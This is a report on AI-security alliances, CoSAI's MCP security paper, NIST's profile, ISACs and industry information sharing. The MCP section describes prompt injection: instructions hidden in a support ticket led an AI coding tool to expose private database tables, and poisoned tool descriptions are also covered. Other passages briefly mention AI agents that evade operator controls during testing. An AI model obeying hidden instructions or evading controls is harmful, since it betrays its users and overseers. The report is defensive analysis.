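Akrites will also act as "maintainer of last resort" for important software with no active maintainer. On a mailing list hosted by Openwall, one developer complained that the Linux Foundation was preparing to take over volunteers' projects after failing to pay them for 20 years. Another participant replied that the provision covers only abandoned software. That is what the announcement promises, but there will be hard cases, such as when a volunteer still maintains a project but refuses to work to a company's deadline.

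Akrites addresses the shortage of repair work more directly than the Open Secure AI Alliance does. Its founders include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as Nvidia and Microsoft, so companies that disagree about open models can evidently work together to fix open-source software. The founders promised engineers and money but did not specify amounts in the announcement.

### Who runs the alliance

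Nvidia launched the alliance without announcing a charter, board, workstreams or schedule. Eight days later, members proposed SAFE, which was the beginning of a workstream. On 2 September the alliance's governance moved to the Linux Foundation, which described itself as a neutral home for the work, according to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026). This made the alliance less a vendor's programme and more a membership non-profit. The foundation now decides who may join, and Weatherford said in October that it had "hundreds and hundreds" of companies waiting for approval.

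In early September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed SAFE as the only current proposal and showed no charter, board or timetable. Linux Foundation projects normally adopt a charter, so one may be in preparation, but the alliance does not appear to have published one by early December. The foundation can be neutral among competing vendors, but it is not neutral on open weights, which it publicly argued for on the day the alliance began.

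When a questioner suggested that the alliance might be only symbolic, Weatherford pointed to the number of participants. According to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, a long membership list "says a great deal about coordination and very little" about whether open models are safer for defence.

### What Nvidia gains

Every organisation that runs its own model must buy or rent hardware. A free model therefore makes Nvidia's chips more useful, much as free software makes computers more useful. Open models could also spread demand for chips across thousands of buyers, leaving Nvidia less dependent on a few large AI developers. Google, one of those developers, also designs its own AI chips.

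Nvidia benefits from closed models too. HotHardware reported that it was negotiating roughly $250 billion in financial guarantees for an OpenAI data centre when it launched the alliance. Nvidia's specific benefit from the alliance is that other members build on its software. Cisco's tool for controlling agents runs on Nvidia's OpenShell, Okta is designing identity controls for OpenShell, and CrowdStrike is adapting an Nvidia model.

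In early September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If the deal closes, Nvidia will own both the company in the alliance's main example and the site where developers share more than three million models. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and compatible with rival chips. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Nvidia also warned that government limits on open-source AI and Chinese models could harm its business. Its request to regulators would therefore help its own sales as well as the public good it describes, though this does not make its argument about defenders wrong.

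### Why some companies are on both sides

Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and Nvidia itself also belong to Project Glasswing, which depends on keeping a model closed. Belonging to both groups is less contradictory than it seems, because the alliance accepts that defenders need both open and closed models.

A security vendor can change the AI model its product uses. It may want the strongest closed model to search for difficult flaws, and a small open one to sort thousands of alerts cheaply on a customer's own machines. CrowdStrike (2026) gave roughly this reason for joining, listing open models and frontier models among the capabilities that defenders need. Cisco's *Shields up* describes how the company tested its own defences with restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft also rents out computing power, so it can earn money from customers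 who run either open or closed models.

Belonging to both also protects a vendor if a developer raises its prices or a government interrupts access. Membership requires little, since members choose what to release and can keep their main products closed. Palo Alto Networks, for example, contributed some tools for securing agents but still charges for the firewalls that deliver its virtual patches.

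## The Coalition for Secure AI and how its guidance compares with NIST's

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes free security guidance. Google and 13 other companies, including Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, launched the coalition on 18 July 2024, almost two years before Mythos.

Adkins and Venables (2024), two Google security executives, wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had spent a year assembling the group. Google had published its own Secure AI Framework in 2023 and wanted other companies to help turn such frameworks into common practice.

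Most of CoSAI's work concerns attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or feeding it hidden instructions. In its charter, CoSAI (2024) left out how to stop models from writing malware or phishing messages. It did plan one project on attackers' use of AI, a framework to help defenders decide where to invest as models get better at attacking. But the six publications that CoSAI (2026) listed in a review of its second year all deal with protecting AI systems, and none deals with the large number of newly found vulnerabilities. These publications are still relevant to defenders, because giving an AI agent access to a company's network also gives attackers a new way in.

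### Who pays and who votes

OASIS Open, a non-profit standards body, hosts CoSAI, and sponsors fund the coalition. CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists annual dues of $70,000 for a Premier sponsor and $31,500 for any other company with at least 2,000 employees. The smallest firms pay $2,600, and universities and non-profit trade associations pay $1,300. In February 2026 the ten Premier sponsors were EY, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, PayPal, Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler, according to OASIS Open (2026).

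The coalition had more than 40 industry partners in late 2025. Forty sponsors, including ten at the Premier level, would pay at most about $1.6 million a year in total, far less than the $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised Glasswing's members. The sponsors probably contribute more through the working time of the employees who write the papers.

Participation is open to everyone, but the power to approve a paper belongs almost entirely to sponsors.

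| Role | Who may hold it | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Anyone | Read drafts, comment, report errors |
| Contributor | Anyone who signs a licence agreement | Propose text or code, join a workstream |
| Maintainer | Anyone the coalition appoints | Accept or reject proposed changes |
| Technical steering committee member | One person from each Premier or founding sponsor, and a few outsiders | Oversee the workstreams, vote on finished papers |
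| Governing board member | One person from each sponsor, and one from the steering committee | Approve papers, set the budget, choose the outsiders |

The Coalition for Secure AI has four workstreams, groups that each write papers on one subject: the software supply chain for AI, preparing defenders, risk governance, and the design of AI agents. Someone whose employer pays the coalition nothing can lead a workstream.

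Each sponsor has one vote on the board, so a firm with eight employees has the same voting power as Google. Sponsors that pay premier dues are guaranteed a seat on the steering committee, but small firms are not unless they were founders. Under governance rules that CoSAI (2024) adopted soon after its launch, the committee has at least two outsiders but no more than one for each workstream. The committee's representative on the board must be one of these outsiders, so that no company has two votes there. In 2026 three other groups joined the committee: the AI Alliance, the Cloud Security Alliance, and OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws.

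The board's co-chairs come from Google and Cisco, and the steering committee's co-chairs come from IBM and Anthropic. According to the membership page, sponsors also get prominent logos and a chance to "attract prospects" by promoting their uses of AI, but the governance rules forbid members to solicit business at meetings.

### How a paper differs from a standard

A CoSAI paper can move from final draft to publication in a few weeks. Once the workstream's contributors agree on the text, the steering committee and the board get five days to review it. The committee then votes, and the board has another three to five days to object. OASIS also requires that contributors get 14 days' notice before the board approves an official release.

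A formal OASIS Standard has to pass several more steps, which OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022) set out:

1. The board approves a draft specification after giving contributors 14 days' notice.
2. After another 14 days' notice, a special majority of the board approves the final specification.
3. Three organisations state that they have used it successfully.
4. The board votes to make it a candidate standard, and the public has 60 days to comment.
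5. OASIS's members get a last chance to object.

The waiting periods add up to about three months, and finding three users could take much longer. OASIS can then submit the standard to international bodies such as ISO.

The third step matters most to a defender, because a paper can be published without evidence that anyone has tried its advice. Standards also give users more legal protection, because companies on the board promise not to enforce their patents against anyone who implements an approved specification. That promise doesn't cover ordinary papers. CoSAI's second-year publications are all papers, frameworks or reports, and none is an OASIS Standard.

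The rules also allow the board to narrow the scope in the coalition's charter but not to widen it, and a specification must fall within that scope. CoSAI would therefore probably need a new project to write a standard on, for example, handling bulk reports of ordinary software flaws.

### The paper on the Model Context Protocol

CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) is a good example of what this process produces. MCP is an open standard, developed by Anthropic, for connecting AI models to other software. A company might run an MCP server that lets an AI assistant search its customer database. The server sends the assistant a written description of each tool it offers, and the model uses these descriptions to choose a tool and fill in the request.

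A model reads descriptions, data and instructions as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a demonstration involving the database company Supabase, researchers hid instructions in a customer support ticket. An AI coding tool that read the ticket through an MCP server could expose private tables, because the server gave the tool direct access to the whole database.

OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) announces nearly forty threats, but the paper's numbered list has only 34. Seven are new with MCP, and eight are older threats that MCP worsens or changes. The other 19 are ordinary problems such as stolen passwords, so more than half the list would be familiar to any competent security team.

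| Problem | What goes wrong | What the paper advises |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | A malicious server hides instructions in a tool's description | Use only approved servers with verified digital signatures, and treat their descriptions as untrusted |
| Overpowered tools | A tool can run any database command | Give each tool one narrow purpose, such as running a prepared query |
| Borrowed credentials | A server acts with all of a user's access rights | Exchange the user's credential for a short-lived one with fewer rights |
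| Unsafe commands | The model writes code that damages the machine | Run the code in an isolated environment, with stronger separation than an ordinary container |
| Shadow servers | Staff install servers that nobody has approved | Keep an inventory and scan for others |
| Approval fatigue | Users agree to every request without reading it | Make requests clear, and do not rely on the user alone |
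| Missing records | Investigators cannot tell what an agent did | Log each tool used, its inputs and the prompt that led to it |

This advice is specific enough for an engineer to act on, and a narrow tool would have limited the damage in the Supabase case. Following the advice is also a lot of work. The paper adjusts some of it to how a company deploys MCP, but does not rank the measures by cost or benefit, as a small company would need.

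The workstream's leads included employees of IBM, Intel and the security firm Adversa AI, and the editors came from Nvidia, Anthropic and Google. Another 21 people contributed, most from large technology companies. Anthropic helped write the security advice for its own protocol, but the paper still criticises the protocol for making authentication optional and calls its assumption that servers can be trusted a "fundamental architectural flaw". Anthropic's involvement may even have helped, because its engineers can change the protocol.

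Intel's influence is harder to judge. The paper recommends running MCP software in trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. It names versions from both Intel and its rival AMD. One passage presents this as a way to get stronger isolation, but a later list includes it among the things organisations "must" do. According to the paper, the technology cannot protect against flaws in the code that runs inside it, so it probably would not have prevented any of the three incidents the paper cites, which all exploited software flaws or overly broad permissions. The recommendation makes sense for a bank that runs its servers on someone else's machines, but it is odd as a requirement for every organisation.

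There is little evidence that organisations use the paper. CoSAI's second-year review lists publications and new members, but no organisation that has adopted the advice. The AI Alliance hosts a guide in which Molloy and Wampler (2025) summarise the paper, but Molloy was one of the paper's leads. Adversa AI, another lead's employer, published its own summary on the day of the release. Adversa AI's *Model context protocol (MCP) risks* (2026) advises readers to test their agents with Adversa's product. Only about 120 users had bookmarked the workstream's files on GitHub, where CoSAI publishes its work, though a security team can use the paper without bookmarking it.

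### Work that members donate

Members also contribute existing work to the coalition. The 2024 charter kept Google's Secure AI Framework separate but allowed Google to contribute it later. Google had done so by November 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). CoSAI members now develop a Risk Map, which helps organisations identify the security risks in an AI system and choose measures against them. CoSAI (2026) announced in February that Cisco had donated Project CodeGuard, which aims to make AI-generated code more secure.

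A company that donates its work spares the coalition months of drafting and lets competitors correct that work. Under OASIS's rules, nobody can delete the donated work, and anyone may reuse it under an open licence. The donor benefits too, because other companies start from its categories and help maintain its project.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The closest US government counterpart is the Cyber AI Profile from NIST, the national standards agency. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of outcomes organisations should aim for, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile applies the framework to one sector or subject, and NIST has already written profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

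The Cyber AI Profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each outcome in the framework, it adds AI-specific considerations and suggests a priority. Under "govern", for example, it recommends that teams understand which business results depend on AI and can respond when an AI system makes a mistake, as Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) explains. This advice is for people who run security programmes, while the MCP paper is mostly for engineers who build and configure the systems.

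NIST drafted its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in stages. *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment* (Collins, 2025) describes a concept paper in February 2025, a workshop in April and a series of meetings that summer. Two employees of NIST and seven of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, wrote the preliminary draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It appeared on 16 December, and the public had 45 days to comment.

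NIST credits more than 6,500 people in its "community of interest" with contributing, according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025). Anyone can apply to join through a web form, so many of them may have done little more than sign up.

In April and May 2026, NIST held three online working sessions on revising the profile, the first of them three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. NIST had planned to release an initial public draft, the next stage before a final version, in 2026. In mid-November, its *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Almost two years after the concept paper, the profile is still a preliminary draft written before Mythos.

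The profile is not legally binding by itself, unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Goodwin Procter, a law firm, calls it "voluntary for most organizations", a phrase that allows for government bodies or contractors whose own rules might require it. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a legal commentary, expects the profile to have wider influence because regulators, federal agencies and people who sue after a breach could use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

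### Speed, openness, authority and upkeep

| | CoSAI's MCP paper | NIST's Cyber AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Approved six weeks after the newest version of the protocol it covers | Began in February 2025, still a preliminary draft in November 2026 |
| Openness | Anyone may contribute, but sponsors approve | Anyone may comment, but NIST decides |
| Authority | Rests on the reputation of its authors | Voluntary, but likely to carry weight with courts and regulators |
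| Upkeep | Second version planned | Further drafts planned |

Comparing their speed is a little unfair to NIST, because a paper on one protocol is a smaller job than a profile for every kind of organisation. Incident response, the work of containing and investigating an attack, allows a fairer comparison. CoSAI published its AI Incident Response Framework, which gives step-by-step instructions for attacks on AI systems, in the autumn of 2025. A year later, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST was planning to update its main incident-response guide to cover AI.

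NIST can move faster on a narrow subject. In October 2026, it and two other federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent evades its operator's controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices came out of a workshop in May, about five months earlier.

CoSAI works quickly, but its MCP paper contains errors. The board approved the paper on 8 January, yet the published text still has the heading "Status: Draft". It also describes three ways of deploying MCP but labels the last one number four. A longer public review might have caught these small mistakes, along with the doubtful "must" about special processors.

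Outsiders can comment on both groups' guidance, and CoSAI's drafting is easier to follow because it happens in public files and archived mailing lists. The two differ in who settles disagreements. If a small utility and Intel disagree about whether to require special hardware, CoSAI's sponsors decide, and Intel was a founding sponsor, whereas no company has a vote at NIST. In practice, large companies can send people to both, while a small utility may struggle to spare anyone for either.

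NIST's guidance is frustratingly slow to arrive, but its authority depends partly on that slowness. Courts and regulators can treat the guidance as a neutral benchmark because NIST sells no security products and consults widely before finishing it.

Keeping guidance up to date is a weakness for both. The MCP paper examined the protocol's June and November 2025 versions, so its advice becomes outdated whenever the protocol changes. In the summer of 2026 CoSAI promised a second version "soon", but the work depends on companies continuing to lend their staff, and sponsors change. Intel, a founding Premier sponsor, had left the top tier by November 2025, and Palo Alto Networks was on the Premier list that month but not in January. Either may have continued as an ordinary sponsor. NIST has permanent staff and a long record of revising its publications, though political instructions can affect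 its work too, as the renaming of the profile showed.

### MOSAIC and the surplus of guidance

CoSAI wrote in its 2024 charter that developers faced a "patchwork" of inconsistent guidelines. By 2026 there was more guidance, including CoSAI's own, and the organisations that write it had formed a new group to align it.

Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination (MOSAIC) began on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only meeting in Arlington, Virginia, called by OWASP's AI Exchange and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) announced the public launch on 18 May in *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). The charter members are CIS, CoSAI, NIST, SANS, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning and two OWASP projects.

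SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) describes someone opening ten documents from ten respected bodies and finding ten definitions of "AI risk". MOSAIC's members want to share their plans, align the guidance they have already published, and agree on basic terms such as safety, security and risk. They do not intend to write another framework.

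Their first tool is a catalogue that links equivalent advice across different documents. A company that follows NIST's framework could look up a recommendation, such as limiting what an AI agent may access, and find the matching advice from OWASP. This could save a lot of reading, particularly for a company whose customers ask it to follow different frameworks. A test version of the catalogue was already available when the group formed.

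The catalogue cannot settle real disagreements because MOSAIC has no power to make a member change or withdraw a document, and its founders chose not to add committees. Each member also has an incentive to keep its own guidance, which brings recognition and, for some, paying members or students. OWASP needed two seats, which suggests how easily separate efforts arise even inside one organisation.

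The overlap is growing quickly in incident response. Since the autumn of 2025, CoSAI has published its framework, NIST and its partners have issued their ten practices, and the Open Secure AI Alliance has drafted SAFE. NIST has yet to publish its revised guide. CoSAI's framework covers attacks on AI systems, NIST's practices cover agents that misbehave in testing, and SAFE would collect reports. But a company whose agent has just done something alarming would first have to work out which of them applied.

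In SANS's 2026 survey, 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked directly to those gaps. SANS argues that conflicting guidance contributes to real security incidents, but these figures don't show that because the survey measured missing skills. Conflicting advice may make the gaps worse. Common definitions would mainly help organisations that already have someone whose job is to read the guidance.

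## Information-sharing centres and the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Banks, hospitals and electricity companies had their own alliances long before Mythos. Organisations in the same sector warn each other about attacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The newer Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) brings together the chief executives of large companies from many sectors. Attackers target most members of the ISACs and ACI, and members have to trust each other with facts that could embarrass them or lead to legal action.

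### How an ISAC works

The US government began encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) in 1998, and financial companies formed one the following year. Most ISACs are non-profits funded by members' dues, and large members usually pay more. Governments support some of them. Until September 2025, the US federal government funded much of the work of the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. The Multi-State ISAC then began charging for membership, so a town that cannot afford the fee may miss its warnings.

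Suppose a bank discovers a fake login page that criminals are using to steal its customers' passwords.

1. The bank removes its customers' details and sends the ISAC the page's address, a sample of any malicious software and a description of the attack.
2. The ISAC's analysts check the report, compare it with others and leave out the bank's name if the bank wants to stay anonymous.
3. They label the report to show how far it may travel. Most ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red means only the people who received the report, amber their organisations and clients who need it, green the wider community and clear anyone at all.
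4. Other banks block the address, often automatically, and search their own records for signs of the same attack.

Most of the benefit of sharing intelligence about an attack goes to the potential next victims. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends sharing intelligence to reduce follow-on attacks. The first victim has already suffered the damage, and shares mainly because it expects the same help in return.

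That expectation depends on trust. In a sector with few companies, members may guess who sent an anonymous report. A leak could reach journalists, competitors or the lawyers of angry customers. An ISAC cannot take back leaked information, though it can expel a member that ignores the labels.

AI may make part of this exchange less useful. An attacker with a capable model can easily use a new web address and a rewritten program for each victim, so lists of known addresses and files would go out of date sooner. Descriptions of an attacker's methods should stay useful for longer, but someone has to read them and adjust the defences, which small organisations struggle to do.

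### What the centres have done about AI

The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, described its work on AI in 2025 in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Its technical committee and special interest groups often discuss attackers' use of AI, and it has separate forums for the subject. It also exchanges reports with other sectors' centres through the National Council of ISACs. The article does not include the number of reports or an example of an attack that a warning stopped, so it does not show how much members benefit from these discussions.

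In 2026 Health-ISAC joined Palo Alto Networks' virtual patching programme, and the Center for Internet Security, which runs the Multi-State ISAC, began its pilot with OpenAI. Both programmes warn members and also help them protect or repair their systems. This suits members with few staff, but in each programme the help comes through one company's products.

### The long wait for an AI-ISAC

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for an ISAC devoted to AI. The plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in collaboration with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's national cyber director. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that this would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

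The IT-ISAC argued that the government did not need a new body. AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or for malware. An ISAC should look at all the threats its members face and tell them which deserve attention. It also knows how an attack would affect its sector. The government could immediately send what it knows about AI-enabled attacks to the existing centres, through channels that already handle sensitive intelligence.

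The IT-ISAC has a stake in this argument, since a new centre could compete with it for members and the government's attention. But the argument is persuasive as far as victims are concerned. A phishing email does a hospital the same harm whether a person or a model wrote it, and the hospital's security staff would not welcome a second stream of warnings.

That argument is less persuasive for AI developers, which have information that victims lack. A developer may notice an account trying to build an exploit with its model, or discover a trick that defeats its safeguards, before any attack. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the new centre would probably let AI companies compare such findings and brief the government, which could then warn infrastructure operators. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency that helps companies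 defend themselves, wanted to design the centre well enough that the industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group".

AI developers could join the IT-ISAC instead of a new centre. The case for a new centre therefore depends on whether they would share more in a body designed for them, and whether that body would quickly pass its warnings to the older centres.

In February the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo", in Andersen's words, with no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that officials were also trying not to duplicate the work of private groups. The government does not appear to have opened the centre by early December, more than 16 months after the Action Plan. Meanwhile, it has set up Gold Eagle, a coordination group that, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, collects and checks flaws that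 companies discover with AI. An AI-ISAC would do some of the same work but would also handle reports of attacks.

CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) describes a report that urges the US government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. AI developers would then form a sector, as banks and power companies do, and could have an ISAC like theirs.

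### The legal cover for sharing

A company that wants to warn others needs approval from its lawyers, who may see more risk than benefit in the warning. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to reduce that risk.

| What a company may fear | What the 2015 Act provides |
|---|---|
| A lawsuit over monitoring its network or sharing data from it | Protection from liability, if the company follows the Act and removes personal information unrelated to the threat |
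| An accusation that competitors are colluding | An exemption from antitrust law for exchanging information about threats |
| A journalist or rival obtaining the report from the government | An exemption from public records laws |
| A regulator using the report against it | Limits on using shared information for enforcement |

The protection covers information about threats, such as a malicious address or a vulnerability, and the steps that counter them. It does not excuse poor security, so a hospital that ignores a known flaw for a year and loses patients' records can still be sued over the breach, even if it shares the attacker's address afterwards. The Act would probably also do little for an AI developer that reports a break-in by its own agent, the kind of incident the Open Secure AI Alliance wants its members to disclose through SAFE.

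Congress passed the Act with a ten-year term. It expired on 30 September 2025, when lawmakers failed to agree on government funding, and Congress revived it in November. Since then Congress has renewed it through short extensions attached to funding bills. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports a second lapse, probably during the brief funding gap at the start of February 2026. The next extension ran to 30 September 2026. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 1 September 2026) reports that a new funding bill moved the date to 11 December. As of late November, Congress had not agreed on a longer extension.

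Members of both parties support a long renewal of the 2015 Act, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, who will support renewal only with an amendment that stops the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint concerns the agency CISA, which dealt with social media companies under President Biden. The Act has the same initials, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two.

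Business groups are trying to bypass the committee through the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 associations wrote to congressional leaders about the bill on 1 November. The House's version would extend the Act to 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to keep the ability to share threat information in real time. The Senate had not begun to debate its version. According to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*, the ACI signed the letter.

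In the letter, the associations argued that the speed of sharing "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides". Michael Daniel, the best available witness, is less alarmed. He runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, and told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Established members evidently continue to trust each other through a short lapse, but a newcomer has no such relationships and would have to ask its lawyers first. Daniel would also be slow to notice organisations that never joined.

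Daniel wants the Act renewed for a medium term and then updated for AI. He thinks its present definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. He also reported that CISA was sending fewer alerts and blamed reduced staffing and funding, which renewing the Act would not restore.

The Act only encourages sharing. A 2022 law requires infrastructure operators to report serious incidents to the government within 72 hours, but its final rules had not taken effect by February 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *White House, CISA Preview Cyber Strategy, CIRCIA Update & AI Security Initiatives*. The White House was still looking for ways to encourage reports in November, when advisers met to consider how operators could disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according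 to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

### Private meetings with the government

Companies also need to meet officials privately to discuss weaknesses, such as those in a power grid, but US law normally requires the government to open advisory committee meetings to the public. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) allowed officials and industry leaders to meet in private. Companies also relied on it to avoid antitrust problems, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

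DHS abolished CIPAC in 2025 with little explanation. By February 2026 it was planning a replacement, tentatively called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience (ANCHOR). Andersen said that it would allow working groups on particular subjects, such as undersea cables, and include operators that had no clear place in CIPAC. He also pointed out that CIPAC's charter had never mentioned cybersecurity. In May the government was still not answering operators' questions about the plan.

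ANCHOR-CI, the successor to CIPAC, reportedly lacks CIPAC's legal protections. If so, the wider range of subjects it covers may not help much. A utility's lawyers could advise against describing an unpatched system in a meeting whose records outsiders might obtain, even though the 2015 Act would protect a written report of the same flaw.

### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Nine companies launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure as a non-profit in February 2026. The founders were AT&T and Lumen from communications, AIG, JPMorganChase and Mastercard from finance, and four energy companies. They had worked together for more than a decade in the Tri-Sector Executive Working Group, which advised the government on infrastructure protection.

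Its leaders gave Cybersecurity Dive two reasons for the change. Companies had learned to cooperate within their own sectors but had few plans for failures that spread between sectors. Phone networks need electricity, for example, and banks need phone networks. The government was also withdrawing from work that companies had expected it to do, since the administration had cut CISA's staff and abolished CIPAC.

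In May the ACI described four lines of work for the following 18 months. Members would study which organisations several sectors depend on, plan a joint response to several emergencies at once, help the government act against attackers, and advise on laws. Michele Guido, then the executive director, gave the example of a natural disaster that hits a region during a major cyberattack. The group wants to settle in advance who would make the important decisions in that situation.

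This goes well beyond what an ISAC does, and existing legal protections may not cover it. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, warned that private alliances lack the government's intelligence and the antitrust immunity that once supported this work. The 2015 Act still lets competitors exchange information about threats, but an agreement between electricity companies about whose customers get power back first might need the kind of protection that CIPAC offered.

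By September, the ACI had nearly 50 member companies, each represented by its chief executive, with Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase as chair. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) named the heads of 16 financial companies, more than from any other sector. It also named seven technology suppliers, including Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Including them makes sense because operators in every sector depend on them, but it means the ACI is no longer purely a group of customers.

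On 25 November, chief executives from six more sectors joined: chemicals, commercial facilities, critical manufacturing, defence, food and agriculture, and health care. The ACI now covers 12 of the 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical. The other four are dams, emergency services, government facilities and nuclear power.

In May the leaders of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) planned to select members from operators with the resources to contribute to projects, and to consult small utilities that know how to handle emergencies. This is a sensible way to get work done, but it excludes the organisations with the greatest shortage of repair staff. The ACI has promised to share its advice with operators of all sizes and expects to admit smaller companies.

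Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, told Cybersecurity Dive that duplicating or bypassing the ISACs could confuse operators. The ACI replied that it did not want to duplicate them, and in November it described a two-way channel with ISACs and trade associations. A competitor with almost the same purpose, the Center for Cross-Sector Coordination (2026), opened on 9 April. It is also a non-profit for infrastructure owners, and its members come from sectors including energy, health care and chemicals. A hospital group might now hear from both bodies as well as from Health-ISAC.

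### What the ACI tells chief executives to do

The ACI published its AI guidance on the day it added the six sectors. *The Warning Before the Wave* contains four questions for chief executives. They should assess the answers within 30 days, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Is Finding Weaknesses Faster Than Companies Can Fix Them*.

| Question | Related advice |
|---|---|
| Which services must we protect first? | Identify the most important systems and deal with outdated technology that supports them |
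| How quickly can we act on a serious weakness? | Install updates faster, reduce the number of systems exposed to the internet, and use temporary protections until a permanent fix is ready |
| Have we proved that we can recover? | Test recovery across systems and suppliers, including several failures at once |
| Who is responsible for the risks that remain? | Make someone accountable for every unresolved risk |

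Little of this advice would be new to a security chief, and the government agencies' guidance makes many of the same points, but this advice is addressed to chief executives. A security chief who has asked for years to replace an old system usually needs money and permission to interrupt a service, and the chief executive can grant both. Advice from Jamie Dimon's group may also carry more weight with other chief executives than advice from a government agency.

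The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (ACI) is also more open than most vendors about the danger of hurrying. It warned that an improvement can itself interrupt a service, and that the volume of work makes testing and gradual rollouts especially important. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 caused such an interruption. The ACI's advice conflicts with the British NCSC's instruction to deal with flaws within hours. Temporary protections resolve the conflict only for attacks that a company can block without changing the software.

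The warning about interruptions also suits the members, because it gives them a ready explanation for the next outage. Geller (2026), in *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*, connects the guidance to recent technology outages. The ACI correctly presented these as a normal risk of upgrading that can occur without any attack.

Suppliers such as Cisco gain more directly, because they sell network equipment and benefit when operators replace old equipment, no matter who wrote the advice. Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, sits on the ACI's board. He endorsed the guidance and stressed that it applies to any company's technology. Unlike the vendor-led alliances, however, the ACI also has many members, such as banks and power companies, that would have to pay for the replacements and have little reason to support needless ones.

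The ACI's announcement includes no figures for how quickly its members install patches. The members could collect such figures privately and publish an average without exposing any one company. The average would show other operators what a well-funded company can achieve, and whether the members follow their own advice.

### What AI developers share among themselves

AI developers have their own non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, which announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including in cyber attacks.

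| | ISAC | Alliance for Critical Infrastructure | Frontier Model Forum agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who shares | Organisations in one sector | Large companies in 12 sectors | A handful of AI developers |
| What they know best | Attacks on their own systems | How one sector's failure affects another | How people misuse or attack AI models |
| Who receives it | Members, within the limits the sender sets | Members, with some guidance for everyone | The developers that signed |

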